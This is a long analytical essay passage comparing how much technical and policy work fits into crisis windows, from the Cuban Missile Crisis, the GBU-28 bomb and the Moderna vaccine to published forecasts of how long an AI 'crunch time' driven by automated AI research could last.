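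The 1914 crisis lasted more than five weeks, from the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June to the outbreak of general war in early August. But many officials did not treat the first weeks as urgent. A senior British diplomat expected the crisis to pass, and as late as 28 July the Kaiser wrote that every reason for war had disappeared. Kennedy's crisis was shorter, but he used the early part of it better because he and his advisers recognized the danger on the first day.

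Kennedy also had 1914 in mind. On 23 October he talked to his brother and two aides about Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, which he had recently read, and how governments had seemed to tumble into war through misunderstanding and pride. His plans were less rigid than the Kaiser's, since he could begin with a blockade and keep an air strike in reserve. But General Power acted on his own authority in 1962, as Winston Churchill, then head of the British navy, had done in 1914 when he called up its reserves after the Cabinet had refused permission.

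Holsti concluded that the ability to delay a response may be necessary for avoiding war but is not sufficient. Leaders must also expect to gain more by waiting than by acting at once, and believe that their opponents see it the same way. On 27 October this second condition was in doubt in Washington, where the ExComm had learned of a new Soviet demand, continued work on the missile sites and the attack on Anderson's plane.

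Other researchers have asked whether careful procedures lead to better outcomes. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, examined American presidential decisions in 19 crises between 1945 and 1975. They looked for seven symptoms of defective decision making:

- leaving out important alternatives
- leaving out important objectives
- failing to examine the costs and risks of the preferred choice
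- searching poorly for information
- processing the available information with a bias
- failing to reconsider options rejected earlier
- failing to plan for implementation, monitoring and setbacks

Decisions made through a defective process tended to have worse results for American interests and were more likely to increase international conflict. But this is a correlation, and an especially difficult crisis might cause both a poor process and a poor result. Historians may also describe a process more generously when they know the crisis ended well.

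A dispute about the study centered on the Cuban case. Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, argued that new evidence made the sources used by Herek and his colleagues look incomplete. He questioned both their conclusions and their criteria for judging a decision process. They answered in the same issue of the journal with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1989). Cuba was the best documented of the 19 cases, so Welch's objection also raises doubts about the ratings of the others. The dispute makes the study's overall pattern less certain but does not refute it.

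Later work supports the general link between process and outcome. In *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, Schafer and Crichlow (2002) studied 31 decisions from between 1975 and 1993. They coded the process from detailed case studies and asked 21 foreign policy experts to rate the outcomes. The group's structure and how it handled information were both related to the outcomes, while features of the situation mattered very little.

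This is only indirect evidence about time, which is one of many features of a situation, but it suggests that a longer deadline would not necessarily help a group with poor procedures. *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996) similarly traces errors in handling information to conditions such as closed-mindedness and the lack of a tradition of impartial leadership or methodical procedures. A government can work on these conditions before a crisis, when it has more time.

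### How much does a peaceful ending prove?

A peaceful ending is weak evidence that the ExComm decided well. If Kennedy's estimate was right, the crisis had at least an even chance of ending without disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that a good decision process succeeds nine times in ten and a poor one six times in ten. Someone who initially thought the ExComm equally likely to have used either should, after seeing one success, put the chance that it used the good process at only 60%. The evidence stays weak whenever a poor process would usually have succeeded as well.

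The policy succeeded partly for reasons that surprised the people who had chosen it. In the December interview Kennedy said the quarantine was more powerful than he and his advisers first expected, because the Soviets were very reluctant to let Americans stop ships with secret equipment on board. He also thought daily low-level flights over Cuba had helped get the IL-28 bombers removed. Castro could not tolerate the flights indefinitely, but he risked a serious reprisal if he shot a plane down. Kennedy said probably no one would have guessed how much the flights would bother Castro.

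The blockade also kept American troops away from the Soviet tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba. Washington did not know that the warheads for these weapons had arrived, so Kennedy put off an invasion for other, sound reasons. Dean Acheson had argued for an air strike, and in 1969 he still believed it had been the right policy. He thought Kennedy had succeeded without one only through remarkable luck. Acheson was probably right that luck mattered, but an air strike would have needed luck too, since the planners expected it to kill Soviet soldiers and miss some of the missiles.

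The agreement Kennedy described is not strong evidence either. He recalled in the interview that his advisers had also been unanimous about the Bay of Pigs, "and the advice was wrong." *Rationality at the Brink*, a 1978 article on the psychology of deterrence, argues that decision-makers in an ambiguous crisis tend to suppress the conflict between wanting to avoid war and wanting to avoid losing prestige, and that Kennedy's reasoning fits this pattern. If so, the advisers' growing confidence during the week may have come partly from a wish to stop feeling torn between the two.

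The evidence for particular choices is better. Kennedy said the quarantine had the advantage of starting at a minimum, so he could do more if it failed. He also refused to retaliate for Anderson's death before checking the facts. Both choices left him other options and would have been sensible even if the crisis had ended badly.

The answer also depends on what counts as the outcome. The settlement of 28 October looks like a success compared with nuclear war. In *Driving Toward Nuclear War*, Glaeser (2025) finds it scandalous that the two governments came so close to war over relatively minor strategic and political gains. On this view, a good process would have prevented the crisis, and the most useful time was the spring and summer of 1962, before either government felt any urgency. In *The Missile Crisis*, Nathan (1975) warned that the crisis had become a misleading model for foreign policy,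 partly because people took it as confirmation that leaders can manage crises.

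## What technical work fits into days, and what needs months?

New technical work helps in a crisis only if people can finish it before the window closes. Somebody first has to detect the gap that the work would fill, and somebody with authority has to decide to fill it. Then people have to build the new system, test it and deploy it. If *W* is the length of the window, the work arrives in time when

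*T*<sub>detect</sub> + *T*<sub>decide</sub> + *T*<sub>build</sub> + *T*<sub>test</sub> + *T*<sub>deploy</sub> < *W*

The sum is correct only if each step starts after the one before it ends. If steps overlap, as when a factory starts production before the tests are over, the total is shorter. People can also cut a step, usually testing, and accept a higher chance of failure. Work that finishes just before the deadline may do little good, because little time is left to use it.

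The ExComm's most dangerous period ran from 16 to 28 October. Work finished later could still have mattered, because the dispute over the IL-28 bombers continued and the Strategic Air Command stayed on high alert until 21 November, as Norris records.

### Three radars turned toward Cuba

In 1962 the main American defense against a surprise missile attack was the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a chain of radars facing north toward the Soviet Union. It could give about 15 minutes' warning, according to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012). No radar covered missiles coming from the south. Without some warning of an attack from there, the Strategic Air Command's bombers might not take off in time.

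The Air Force improvised a southern warning system, code-named Falling Leaves, from three radars that already had other jobs. Kelly (2012), in *Operation Falling Leaves*, reprints long passages about it from *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of nuclear accidents by the political scientist Scott Sagan. The radars came into use one at a time:

| Radar | Earlier job | Change | Working from | Days after 16 Oct |
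|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moorestown, New Jersey | Tracking objects in space | Turned toward Cuba | 24 Oct | 8 |
| Laredo, Texas | Tracking objects in space | Turned toward Cuba on 26 Oct, with display equipment from Alaska | Night of 28–29 Oct | 12 to 13 |
| Thomasville, Alabama | Finding aircraft | Fitted with sensor equipment from two other stations | Before dawn on 30 Oct | 14 |

The Moorestown radar was working four days before Khrushchev's broadcast. The other two radars were ready too late for the thirteen days but in time for the November dispute.

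The work at Thomasville has the clearest dates. *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis*, an official history by McMullen, Volan and colleagues, reports that the command announced the modification on 26 October. The extra equipment came from stations in Pennsylvania and Virginia, which had recently used it in tests. Sperry Corporation engineers worked with the local radar squadron from 27 to 29 October and finished on schedule.

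The radar work took three days but began eleven days after Kennedy saw the photographs. An order on the first afternoon might have had the radar ready by about 20 October, saving more than a week, whereas faster engineering could have saved a day or two at most. The secrecy of the first week probably explains some of the delay, because contractors and radar crews would have needed to know why they were pointing equipment at Cuba.

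Three days were enough because the radar, its tower, its crew and the borrowed equipment all existed already. The same command's attempt to improve its ordinary radar coverage of southern Florida the year before went much more slowly. In June 1961 it expected two new height-finding radars at Richmond, near Miami, to be ready on 1 September, but the date slipped four times, finally to the end of February 1962. The tower extensions arrived incomplete, the contractor left, and staff found that 235 parts were missing. This project had no crisis behind it, so the comparison overstates how slow new construction has to be, although urgency alone would not have produced the missing parts.

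NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command, had a similar experience with submarine-launched missiles. In early 1962 it asked for a system to detect them, and it then examined several designs. Its historical summary for the second half of 1963 dates its recommendation to March of that year. One of the two options was to modify radars of the same model as Thomasville's, and NORAD considered even this an interim solution. Choosing a lasting system took over a year, while adapting one radar for an emergency took three days.

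The haste made the emergency system unreliable. The Laredo radar was short of spare parts and had no maintenance instructions for its borrowed displays. Its control center had poorly trained contractor crews, who had no quick and accurate way to test the system. Thomasville was out of action for more than 16 percent of the emergency. At first, its secret written messages took over two hours to reach headquarters, although a missile from Cuba might arrive within five minutes of detection. But the station's telephone line was fast enough for a voice warning.

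The operators had two false alarms before the second radar was working. On 26 October the Air Force test-fired a Titan II missile from Florida. Nobody had told the operators at Moorestown, who saw an unidentified missile appear on their screens. It took them a few tense minutes to see that it was heading southeast, away from the United States. The Pentagon had already canceled another test, planned for 24 October, because the missile's path crossed Cuba and the Cubans or Soviets might have mistaken it for an attack. The Pentagon had not considered that American radar crews might make the same mistake.

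This problem was easy to fix in the time available. An air defense officer flew to Florida to explain it, and by 27 October the test center had changed its rules for announcing launches. Sagan found no later alarms from test missiles. The fix required people who knew about the danger and could give each other orders, but no new equipment.

The second alarm, on 28 October, was more frightening. According to Sagan's account, which Connor reported in *Military `bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis*, NORAD heard that a nuclear missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. When nothing exploded, the staff discovered that a radar operator had inserted a test tape simulating an attack. Laredo, which could have checked the report, did not start working until that night.

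Slow development would not necessarily have prevented such an error. In 1960 one of the northern radars, in Greenland, reported echoes from the moon as a missile attack. In November 1979, after NORAD had had years to improve its computers, software for simulating an attack got into its live warning display. But by then officers could check other sensors, which showed no launches. In October 1962, by contrast, the Air Force had switched on the first southern radar before its backups were ready, reasoning that some warning was better than none.

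The official report on Falling Leaves mentioned no serious false warnings and recommended setting up the system again in any future crisis. Sagan found at least three false warnings in the operators' logs, which are better evidence than the report because crews wrote them at the time. The report may still be right that the system was worth having, but with perhaps five minutes' notice, the system could have saved only bombers ready for immediate takeoff.

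Older measures also protected the bombers. Norris reports that 183 B-47s scattered to 32 military and civilian airfields within 24 hours of the order, and that the number of armed B-52s taking off each day rose from 12 to 66. Both measures followed existing plans and needed no new radar.

### The first Minuteman missiles

The Minuteman was a new solid-fuel intercontinental missile that could sit in an underground silo, ready to fire at short notice. The Air Force had begun developing it in 1958 and first flew it in February 1961. Workers started building the silos around Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana the following month. When the crisis came, the first missiles there were almost ready. Two went on alert on 27 October and two more the next day. Nine were on alert by the 30th, and twenty by 11 December.

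The crisis could speed up only the last step of the Minuteman project, which was more than four years old. Even then, crews had to work around an incomplete system, because the design normally required officers in two separate underground control centers to agree before a launch, and Malmstrom had only one center ready.

Sagan told a conference that officers had "jerry-rigged" the missiles so that they could launch them immediately without authorization from Washington. According to Connor, Sagan also claimed that someone altered evidence during a later investigation to hide this from higher authorities. Connor's newspaper report does not quote the evidence, so the alleged cover-up is hard to judge from it. The technical compromise is easier to believe, since the crews had to bring a system designed for two centers into service with only one.

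Nobody fired a missile from Malmstrom, but that does not show the arrangement was safe. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that nuclear weapons are designed with several safeguards, so an accidental launch requires several failures. Most recorded incidents involved only one or two. Removing a safeguard may therefore seem harmless until something else goes wrong, which is more likely in a crisis because people make more mistakes under pressure.

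The extra risk brought little benefit during the thirteen days. One day before the settlement, the first two Minutemen joined a force with well over a hundred intercontinental missiles and hundreds of bombers. The officers could not have known that the crisis was about to ease, and twenty missiles would have been more useful in a longer confrontation. But the United States would have lost almost nothing in October if they had finished the second control center first.

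The Air Force also converted test missiles into weapons at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. On 23 October combat crews took over the Minutemen there from contractors and research staff, programmed targets, and replaced the test nose cones with nuclear warheads. By 30 October nine missiles of three types were ready for war. Five of the nine were Minutemen, and two of those came off alert on 1 and 2 November for repairs to their guidance and control equipment.

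This conversion was quick partly because the Strategic Air Command and the command that developed missiles already had an agreement for transferring test missiles in an emergency. They used it for the first time on 24 October, and Norris counts 36 missiles transferred over the next month. Without the agreement, officers would have had to settle who controlled the missiles while they were trying to arm them.

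The agreement did not resolve what to do about the tests themselves. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), an Atlas missile was ready for a test launch at Vandenberg when the alert began, and the crew launched it at 4 a.m. on 26 October. Sagan argued that nobody had considered how the launch might look to Soviet intelligence. If the Soviets knew that the other missiles at the base now carried warheads, they might have mistaken the routine test for the start of an attack.

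### Moving equipment in a hurry

Most of the military effort during the crisis went into moving and preparing existing equipment. The Strategic Air Command more than doubled its ready nuclear weapons in sixteen days, from 1,422 on 19 October to 2,952 on 4 November. At Holy Loch in Scotland, crews got two missile submarines to sea within 24 hours, although both were under repair and one still had to load torpedoes.

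The army brought anti-aircraft weapons to southern Florida roughly in the order it could find them. Self-propelled guns of Second World War design arrived at Homestead Air Force Base on 25 October and could engage only low-flying planes in daylight. The modern Hawk missile reached Key West at about the same time, and by 26 October two batteries there had 18 missiles each. Hawks did not reach Homestead until 2 November, when the longer-range Nike Hercules also arrived. McMullen and colleagues call the Hawk deployment an unqualified success.

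The historian Gregory Ball writes in *1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*, an Air Force account, that the service stripped air defenses elsewhere in the country to protect the southeast and used 400 obsolete aircraft in its airlift. The base at McCoy, in central Florida, was already crowded with tactical aircraft when extra radar planes arrived.

Adding equipment did not always improve coverage. McMullen and colleagues report that many participants considered low-level radar coverage the weakest part of the air defense build-up. The additional planes and ships overloaded the communications system, and some low-flying aircraft escaped detection near Key West. The squadron that flew the radar planes grew from five aircraft to twelve but complained that it had received only one of the contingency plans for Cuba. Supplying the missing plans would have taken far less time than moving seven aircraft across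 the country.

Reconnaissance units needed ground support as well as planes. One Air Force wing had to set up darkrooms and mobile photo laboratories, and it flew its first low-level mission over Cuba on 26 October, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. Low-level flights had begun three days earlier. The wing's aircraft then took photographs for possible strikes and later of the Soviets dismantling the missile sites.

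### The U-2 and the plans of 1962

The U-2, the type of aircraft that found the missiles, took far longer than thirteen days to develop, even though it was one of the faster aircraft projects of the Cold War. The Air Force turned down Lockheed's design in 1954, but the CIA took it up, and President Eisenhower approved the project on 24 November 1954. The aircraft first flew about eight months later, in August 1955, and made its first flight over the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956.

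That makes about nineteen months from approval to the first flight over the Soviet Union. Getting the plane into the air took less than half of that time, and the rest went largely to tests, training and preparing for operations. Engines tended to shut down at high altitude, and pilots had to learn to fly a fragile plane while wearing pressure suits. The project was quick partly because Lockheed could use an existing type of jet engine and borrow ideas from a fighter it had already designed. The camera and the high-altitude fuel had to be developed separately.

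By October 1962 the government could adapt the U-2 program within days. Just before it discovered the missiles, it moved responsibility for the Cuban flights from the CIA to the Air Force and briefly trained Air Force pilots on the CIA's more powerful version of the plane. If the United States had started designing a high-altitude spy plane on the day the first missiles reached Cuba, the plane would not have been ready until long after the missiles were ready to fire.

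Military planning also predated the crisis. The armed forces already had Plan 312 for air strikes on Cuba, Plan 314 for an invasion and Plan 316 for an invasion with less preparation. In early October, before a U-2 had photographed any missiles, Admiral Robert Dennison, the Atlantic commander, told his forces to be as ready as possible for the air-strike plan by 20 October. These preparations are one reason a strike on 21 or 22 October was a real option when Kennedy met the National Security Council.

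On 23 August, Kennedy ordered contingency planning in National Security Action Memorandum 181. Officials were to study the effects of Soviet missiles in Cuba that could reach the United States, and whether to announce that Washington would not tolerate them. They were also to compare three ways of destroying such weapons: a narrow attack on the missiles, a broader attack on military targets, and an invasion. Kennedy listed much the same three options at the first ExComm meeting, almost eight weeks later.

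The memorandum also asked the Defense Department what could be done to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Officials therefore had time to think about both the attack that Kennedy first favored and the concession that helped end the crisis. Despite the August studies, the Pentagon still had no specific plan on 16 October for a strike on the missiles alone. Weighing the advantages of a small strike takes much less work than choosing its targets, aircraft and bombs.

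Air defense planners had started even earlier. McMullen and colleagues describe a January 1961 plan to strengthen southern Florida's defenses, and a test that April put a makeshift system in place. In the same months, under a 1960 decision, the Air Force was moving the area's only permanent fighter squadron to Massachusetts. Planners later arranged to keep four interceptors in southern Florida, so the command had at least a small force and some experience to build on in October 1962.

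### Weapon locks and the hotline

Some technical projects that might have reduced the danger were unfinished when the crisis began. The best known was the permissive action link, an electronic or electromechanical lock that prevents people from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. In late 1960, a congressional committee visited NATO bases and found American nuclear weapons on allied aircraft with very little physical protection. Engineers at Sandia, a weapons laboratory, already had ideas for a lock.

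On 6 June 1962, Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which ordered such locks for the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands. The crisis began 132 days later, when the program was still in its early stages. Fitting the locks meant paying for them, modifying several kinds of weapon, distributing codes and training crews in many countries. Some American tactical weapons still lacked them in the mid-1970s.

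Kennedy used orders instead. The Joint Chiefs at first thought existing instructions were sufficient, but Kennedy insisted on a new message. On 22 October they instructed the American commander in Europe that nobody was to fire the Jupiters without the president's specific permission. If anyone tried, the American guards were to destroy or disable the weapons. An order can cross the Atlantic in minutes, but unlike a lock, it works only if the guards receive and obey it.

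The memorandum covered weapons in NATO commands, so completing the program would not have reduced the risks from the Minutemen in Montana or from Soviet torpedoes. Faster work on the locks therefore might not have made the crisis much safer. The locks would have helped most if fighting had begun in Turkey or Italy.

A direct link between Washington and Moscow would have addressed the message delays more clearly. People had suggested one before 1962, but neither government had made it a priority. After the crisis the sequence was as follows:

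- **12 December 1962.** The United States proposes direct communication links at the disarmament talks in Geneva.
- **5 April 1963.** The Soviet Union says it is willing to agree.
- **20 June 1963.** The two governments sign a memorandum in Geneva.
- **30 August 1963.** The hotline opens.

The Washington-Moscow hotline took 306 days from Khrushchev's broadcast, and 235 of them passed before the two governments signed the agreement. The engineers then set it up in 71 days without any scientific advance, using teleprinters (machines that print typed messages sent over a wire), existing encryption equipment, a cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a backup radio link through Tangier.

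In a crisis, two frightened governments might have agreed in far less than the 235 days it took them, but the 71 days of installation alone were more than five times as long as the thirteen-day window. A cruder link might have taken less time, but each side would still have had to trust the other's equipment enough to put it next to its leaders' offices when trust was scarce.

### A bomb in weeks

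In 1991 the United States built a new weapon during a short war. The air campaign against Iraq began on 17 January, and American commanders soon found that their bombs could not reach the deepest Iraqi command bunkers. About a week into the fighting, the Air Force asked industry for ideas. This led to the GBU-28, a laser-guided bomb weighing nearly 5,000 pounds that could break through deep layers of earth and concrete.

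A bomb of this kind needed a long, narrow and very strong steel body. The team used surplus barrels from eight-inch army howitzers instead of forging one. Workers at Watervliet Arsenal in New York began machining the barrels on 1 February. At Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, laboratory staff stood a bomb body upright in the ground and poured in the explosive by hand. The guidance kit came from an existing family of laser-guided bombs.

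The first two bombs were ready on 16 and 17 February, two days after the project received official approval. In one test, a bomb dropped from an aircraft went more than 100 feet into the ground. On 26 February, engineers fired another on a rocket sled through more than 20 feet of concrete. The next day two bombs arrived in the Gulf, and within hours F-111s dropped them on a bunker at Taji, north of Baghdad. One missed and the other hit. The cease-fire took effect on the morning of 28 February.

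The Gulf War lasted 42 days, and the GBU-28 bomb was first used a few hours before it ended, about five weeks after the request for ideas. Official approval came thirteen days before first use, but that figure understates the development time because machining had begun two weeks before the approval. The same project, started from nothing on 16 October 1962, would have delivered its bombs in the second half of November.

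The bomb arrived too late to affect the outcome of the war. Building it at all was still impressive, and the team did it by combining proven parts and testing very little. They could accept so little testing because a failure would probably have meant a bomb that missed or did not explode, and the crews already faced much larger dangers.

### A vaccine in months

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine had a faster design stage than the GBU-28 but took much longer to reach users. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020 (10 January in the United States). Two days later, Moderna and scientists at the US National Institutes of Health had chosen the sequence for their vaccine. Regulators authorized it for emergency use on 18 December, 340 days after that choice. The two projects compare as follows:

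| Step | GBU-28, 1991 | Moderna vaccine, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Request for ideas, about 24 January | Virus sequence, 11 January |
| Design | About a week | Two days |
| First units made | 16 and 17 February | 7 February |
| Testing | Days, ending on 26 February | First volunteer on 16 March; main results on 16 and 30 November |
| First regular use | 27 February | Late December |
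| Total time | About five weeks | A little over eleven months |

The vaccine uses messenger RNA, a molecule that gives cells instructions for making a protein, in this case the spike on the virus's surface. The immune system then learns to recognize the spike. Changing the target mostly means changing the RNA sequence, so the designers could work from a computer file without a sample of the virus.

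The two-day vaccine design relied on years of earlier research. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to modify RNA so that it provoked a less harmful immune reaction. Other scientists developed tiny fat particles to carry RNA into cells. By 2017, research on MERS, another coronavirus disease, had shown how two small changes could hold the spike protein in the right shape. Moderna had tested other RNA vaccines in people and was already working with the National Institutes of Health. Designing a vaccine for an unfamiliar type of virus would probably have taken much longer.

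Testing took 277 days from the first volunteer to authorization, about four-fifths of the time between choosing the sequence and authorization. Early trials looked for side effects and compared doses. The final trial began on 27 July and enrolled about 30,000 people, half of whom received a placebo. Its first results, on 16 November, showed 90 cases of COVID-19 in the placebo group and 5 in the vaccinated group.

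Extra money and staff could not remove all of this time. Participants received their second dose 28 days after the first. The main analysis counted only illnesses that began at least 14 days after the second dose, so nobody could contribute to the main result for the first 42 days. The researchers then had to wait for enough participants to catch the virus naturally. Regulators also wanted at least two months of safety data after the second dose for half of the participants. Training a large AI model has a minimum time too, but that minimum depends on the computing power available.

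Some of the delay in testing COVID-19 vaccines was a choice. In 2020 several researchers proposed vaccinating volunteers and then deliberately infecting them, which would have shortened the wait for cases. Critics objected that doctors had no reliable treatment for volunteers who fell seriously ill, and that a small trial of young, healthy people would show little about rare side effects or how well the vaccine protected older people. A vaccine intended for hundreds of millions of healthy people required more evidence before use than a bomb did.

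Moderna and its partners saved months by expanding their factories during the trials, before they had results, so the money would have been wasted if the vaccine had failed. The US government agreed in April 2020 to support Moderna's development and manufacturing, and in August it ordered 100 million doses. Even so, Moderna expected to have only about 20 million doses for the United States by the end of the year, enough for 10 million people. All American adults became eligible for a vaccine only on 19 April 2021, by which time other companies were supplying doses too.

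The vaccine took far too long to have helped in a thirteen-day crisis. It also came too late for the more than 300,000 Americans who had died of COVID-19 by mid-December 2020. But a pandemic has no single deadline like the end of a war or the arrival of a ship at a blockade line. Most Americans had still not caught the virus, so each month saved in testing or production could prevent more deaths.

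## How long is AI crunch time expected to last?

The Air Force adapted a radar in three days, and Moderna took about eleven months to bring a vaccine into use. For AI, the comparable question is how much safety work people could finish during "crunch time," as many AI safety researchers call the period just before transformative AI. Transformative AI means AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody has lived through an AI crunch time, so estimates of its length depend on models, personal forecasts and when the forecaster starts and stops counting.

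### What people mean by crunch time

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In 2021, some people working on it used "final crunch time" to mean the last few months to few years before it had to be solved. They thought researchers might achieve the most in that period, because they could experiment on systems much like the ones they had to make safe. If so, earlier work would be valuable mainly as preparation, such as learning the relevant fields and practicing with new research tools.

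The essay series *Slowing AI* places crunch time shortly before companies deploy the models that matter most for safety. Time may be more valuable then because researchers would have stronger AI tools and a better idea of what the dangerous systems look like, and governments would be more willing to act. But a company that uses its lead over rivals to slow down early can't use the same months to slow down later.

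By 2023 some people were using the term "crunch time" more cautiously. They looked at how all the decisions that affect how transformative AI turns out are spread over time, and used the term for a possible cluster of important decisions that people can still influence. Crunch time might last a day or five years, and involve one decision by one company or many thousands of decisions by many thousands of people. It might also never happen, because the important decisions are already past, come in several separate clusters, or lose importance gradually as people lose control.

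People might not recognize crunch time while they are in it. A single company could hold the key information, or experts could think for years that the odds it has begun are about even. In 1962, Kennedy and his advisers knew on the first morning that they had a crisis. If nobody agrees in advance on the signs of crunch time, people could spend much of it arguing about whether it has begun.

Crunch time is different from a crisis window, which starts when someone learns of a particular danger. A two-year crunch time could contain many windows of a few days each, or one that lasts most of the period.

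### How automated research could speed up AI

The length of crunch time depends heavily on how much AI can speed up its own development. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. Its 22 authors include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies trying to automate AI research. The paper concentrates on software, because a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost at once, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

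Anthropic reports that AI systems completed 26% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. The main calculation by Chan and colleagues starts later, when AI can do all AI research and development.

From then on, better AI would amount to a larger research staff. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that AI systems with expert-level skill would need no more computing power to run than today's.

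More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because the easier discoveries tend to come first. The "returns to research effort," written *r*, describe the balance. If *r* is above 1, the growing workforce outweighs the growing difficulty and progress accelerates. At exactly 1 the pace stays the same, and below 1 progress fades. Chan and colleagues describe the growth of software quality, *A*, with this equation:

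d*A*/d*t* = *A*<sup>1−β</sup>*E*<sup>λ</sup>

*E* is the amount of research labor, λ measures how much additional labor helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. They assume that after full automation *E* grows in proportion to *A*, so software that is twice as good provides twice as much research labor. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>. It rises over time only if λ is greater than β, which means that *r*, the ratio λ/β, is greater than 1.

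Ho and Whitfill, whose work Chan and colleagues use, estimated *r* from historical data in three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The calculation then goes as follows:

- Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39.
- Each doubling of software quality multiplies the pace of progress by 2<sup>0.39</sup>, or about 1.31. The next doubling therefore takes about 76% as long.
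- Progress becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings.
- The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements need to halve the computing power for training a system of given ability. Nine doublings, each shorter than the last, add up to about 17 months.

By the end, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks. The 8.5 doublings would take a little over three years at today's pace.

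Most of the acceleration comes late. With the same equation and numbers, the pace takes about nine and a half months to double, but it goes from five to ten times today's level in the last two months. Someone judging by the first half of the period could easily overestimate the time left.

The result is also sensitive to *r*. If β and the first doubling time stay the same, an *r* of 1.2 lengthens the 17 months to about 31, and 1.9 shortens them to about 9. The data do not rule out a value below 1, at which progress would not accelerate. The 90% intervals for the three areas run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71, and from 1.07 to 3.21.

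The estimates of *r* may be too high, because the historical data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and some gains that look like better software may have needed bigger computers. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make them too low. *r* cannot stay above 1 forever, because software will eventually approach physical limits.

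### Four frictions

The 17-month figure accounts for only diminishing returns, the first of four frictions that Chan and colleagues discuss. The other three could slow the acceleration or prevent it.

Researchers need computing power to run experiments and data to train models. It is unclear whether experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. If they do, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. Small experiments may reveal little about very large systems, but researchers already extrapolate from them with some success. Data are a smaller problem in mathematics and programming, where a system can try many solutions and learn from which ones work. In biology, the system may have to wait for laboratory results.

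Progress could also slow because some research tasks may resist automation. Even if AI did 95% of the work at enormous speed, the project could still be delayed while people did the rest. Davidson and colleagues, whom Chan and colleagues cite, find that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle overcome this bottleneck, but nobody has good data on which tasks will be left for people.

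The last friction is waiting time, since training a leading AI model can take three months or more. At ten times today's pace, developers would make two and a half years' worth of today's progress in those three months. Such a pace probably could not continue if each advance needed a new run of that length. Developers would have to train models faster or keep improving the same one. They already do some of both, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far these methods can go.

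I can't see how to settle this from theory alone, and neither can they. They recommend that governments require companies to report how much each bottleneck slows them down.

### Forecasts in calendar time

Published forecasts measure different stretches of this period, so their numbers are not directly comparable:

| Source | Counting starts | Counting ends | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | AI can do all AI research | Progress is ten times faster | About 17 months, if nothing else slows it |
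| AI Futures Project's model, 2025 | AI can do all of a leading company's coding | Superintelligence | 26% chance of under one year, 43% of under three |
| Eli Lifland's own view, 2025 | Same | Same | 30% chance of under one year, 60% of under three |
| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could do all of them | Median of three years |

The second and third rows come from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation by a small forecasting group. The model defines superintelligence as AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland, one of the forecasters, raised the odds of a fast transition above the model's output, partly because the model leaves out automated chip design and production. He still gave a 40% chance that the transition would take three years or more.

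The simulation is less favorable to a software-driven explosion than the calculation by Chan and colleagues. It focuses on "research taste," the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. In its median case, if only taste improved, each doubling of the speed-up from AI research would take 20% longer than the last. Doublings got faster in 38% of runs. More computing power and better coding also contribute to progress in the model, so the transition could still be short even if doublings slow down when only taste improves.

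In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began simulating the training runs that developers need to apply software improvements, which made the predicted transition somewhat slower. One forecaster also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of his simulations, in case real research has delays that the model omits. All the group's forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so they do not account for a government or company deciding to slow down.

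The three-year estimate in the last row is from a report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization. It starts from a much lower level of automation than the other estimates, so it includes a gradual build-up that they partly leave out. Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns, a possibility Chan and colleagues also examine.

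In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 for the arrival of transformative AI, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. A late arrival would not necessarily mean a long crunch time, since development could be slow for decades and then accelerate suddenly. Ord also doubts that the uncertainty will clear up before it is too late for most careful responses. If he is right, the time in which such responses are possible may be much shorter than crunch time as a whole.

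Governments could also lengthen the period on purpose. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario the group recommends but does not predict, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the group puts the chance of this plan or something like it at 5% to 20%.

### The missile crisis in 31 hours

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) imagines the events of the century after 1925 happening in ten years. In this scenario, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum, and Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. The paper quotes Robert Kennedy's remark that a decision within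 twenty-four hours would have been riskier.
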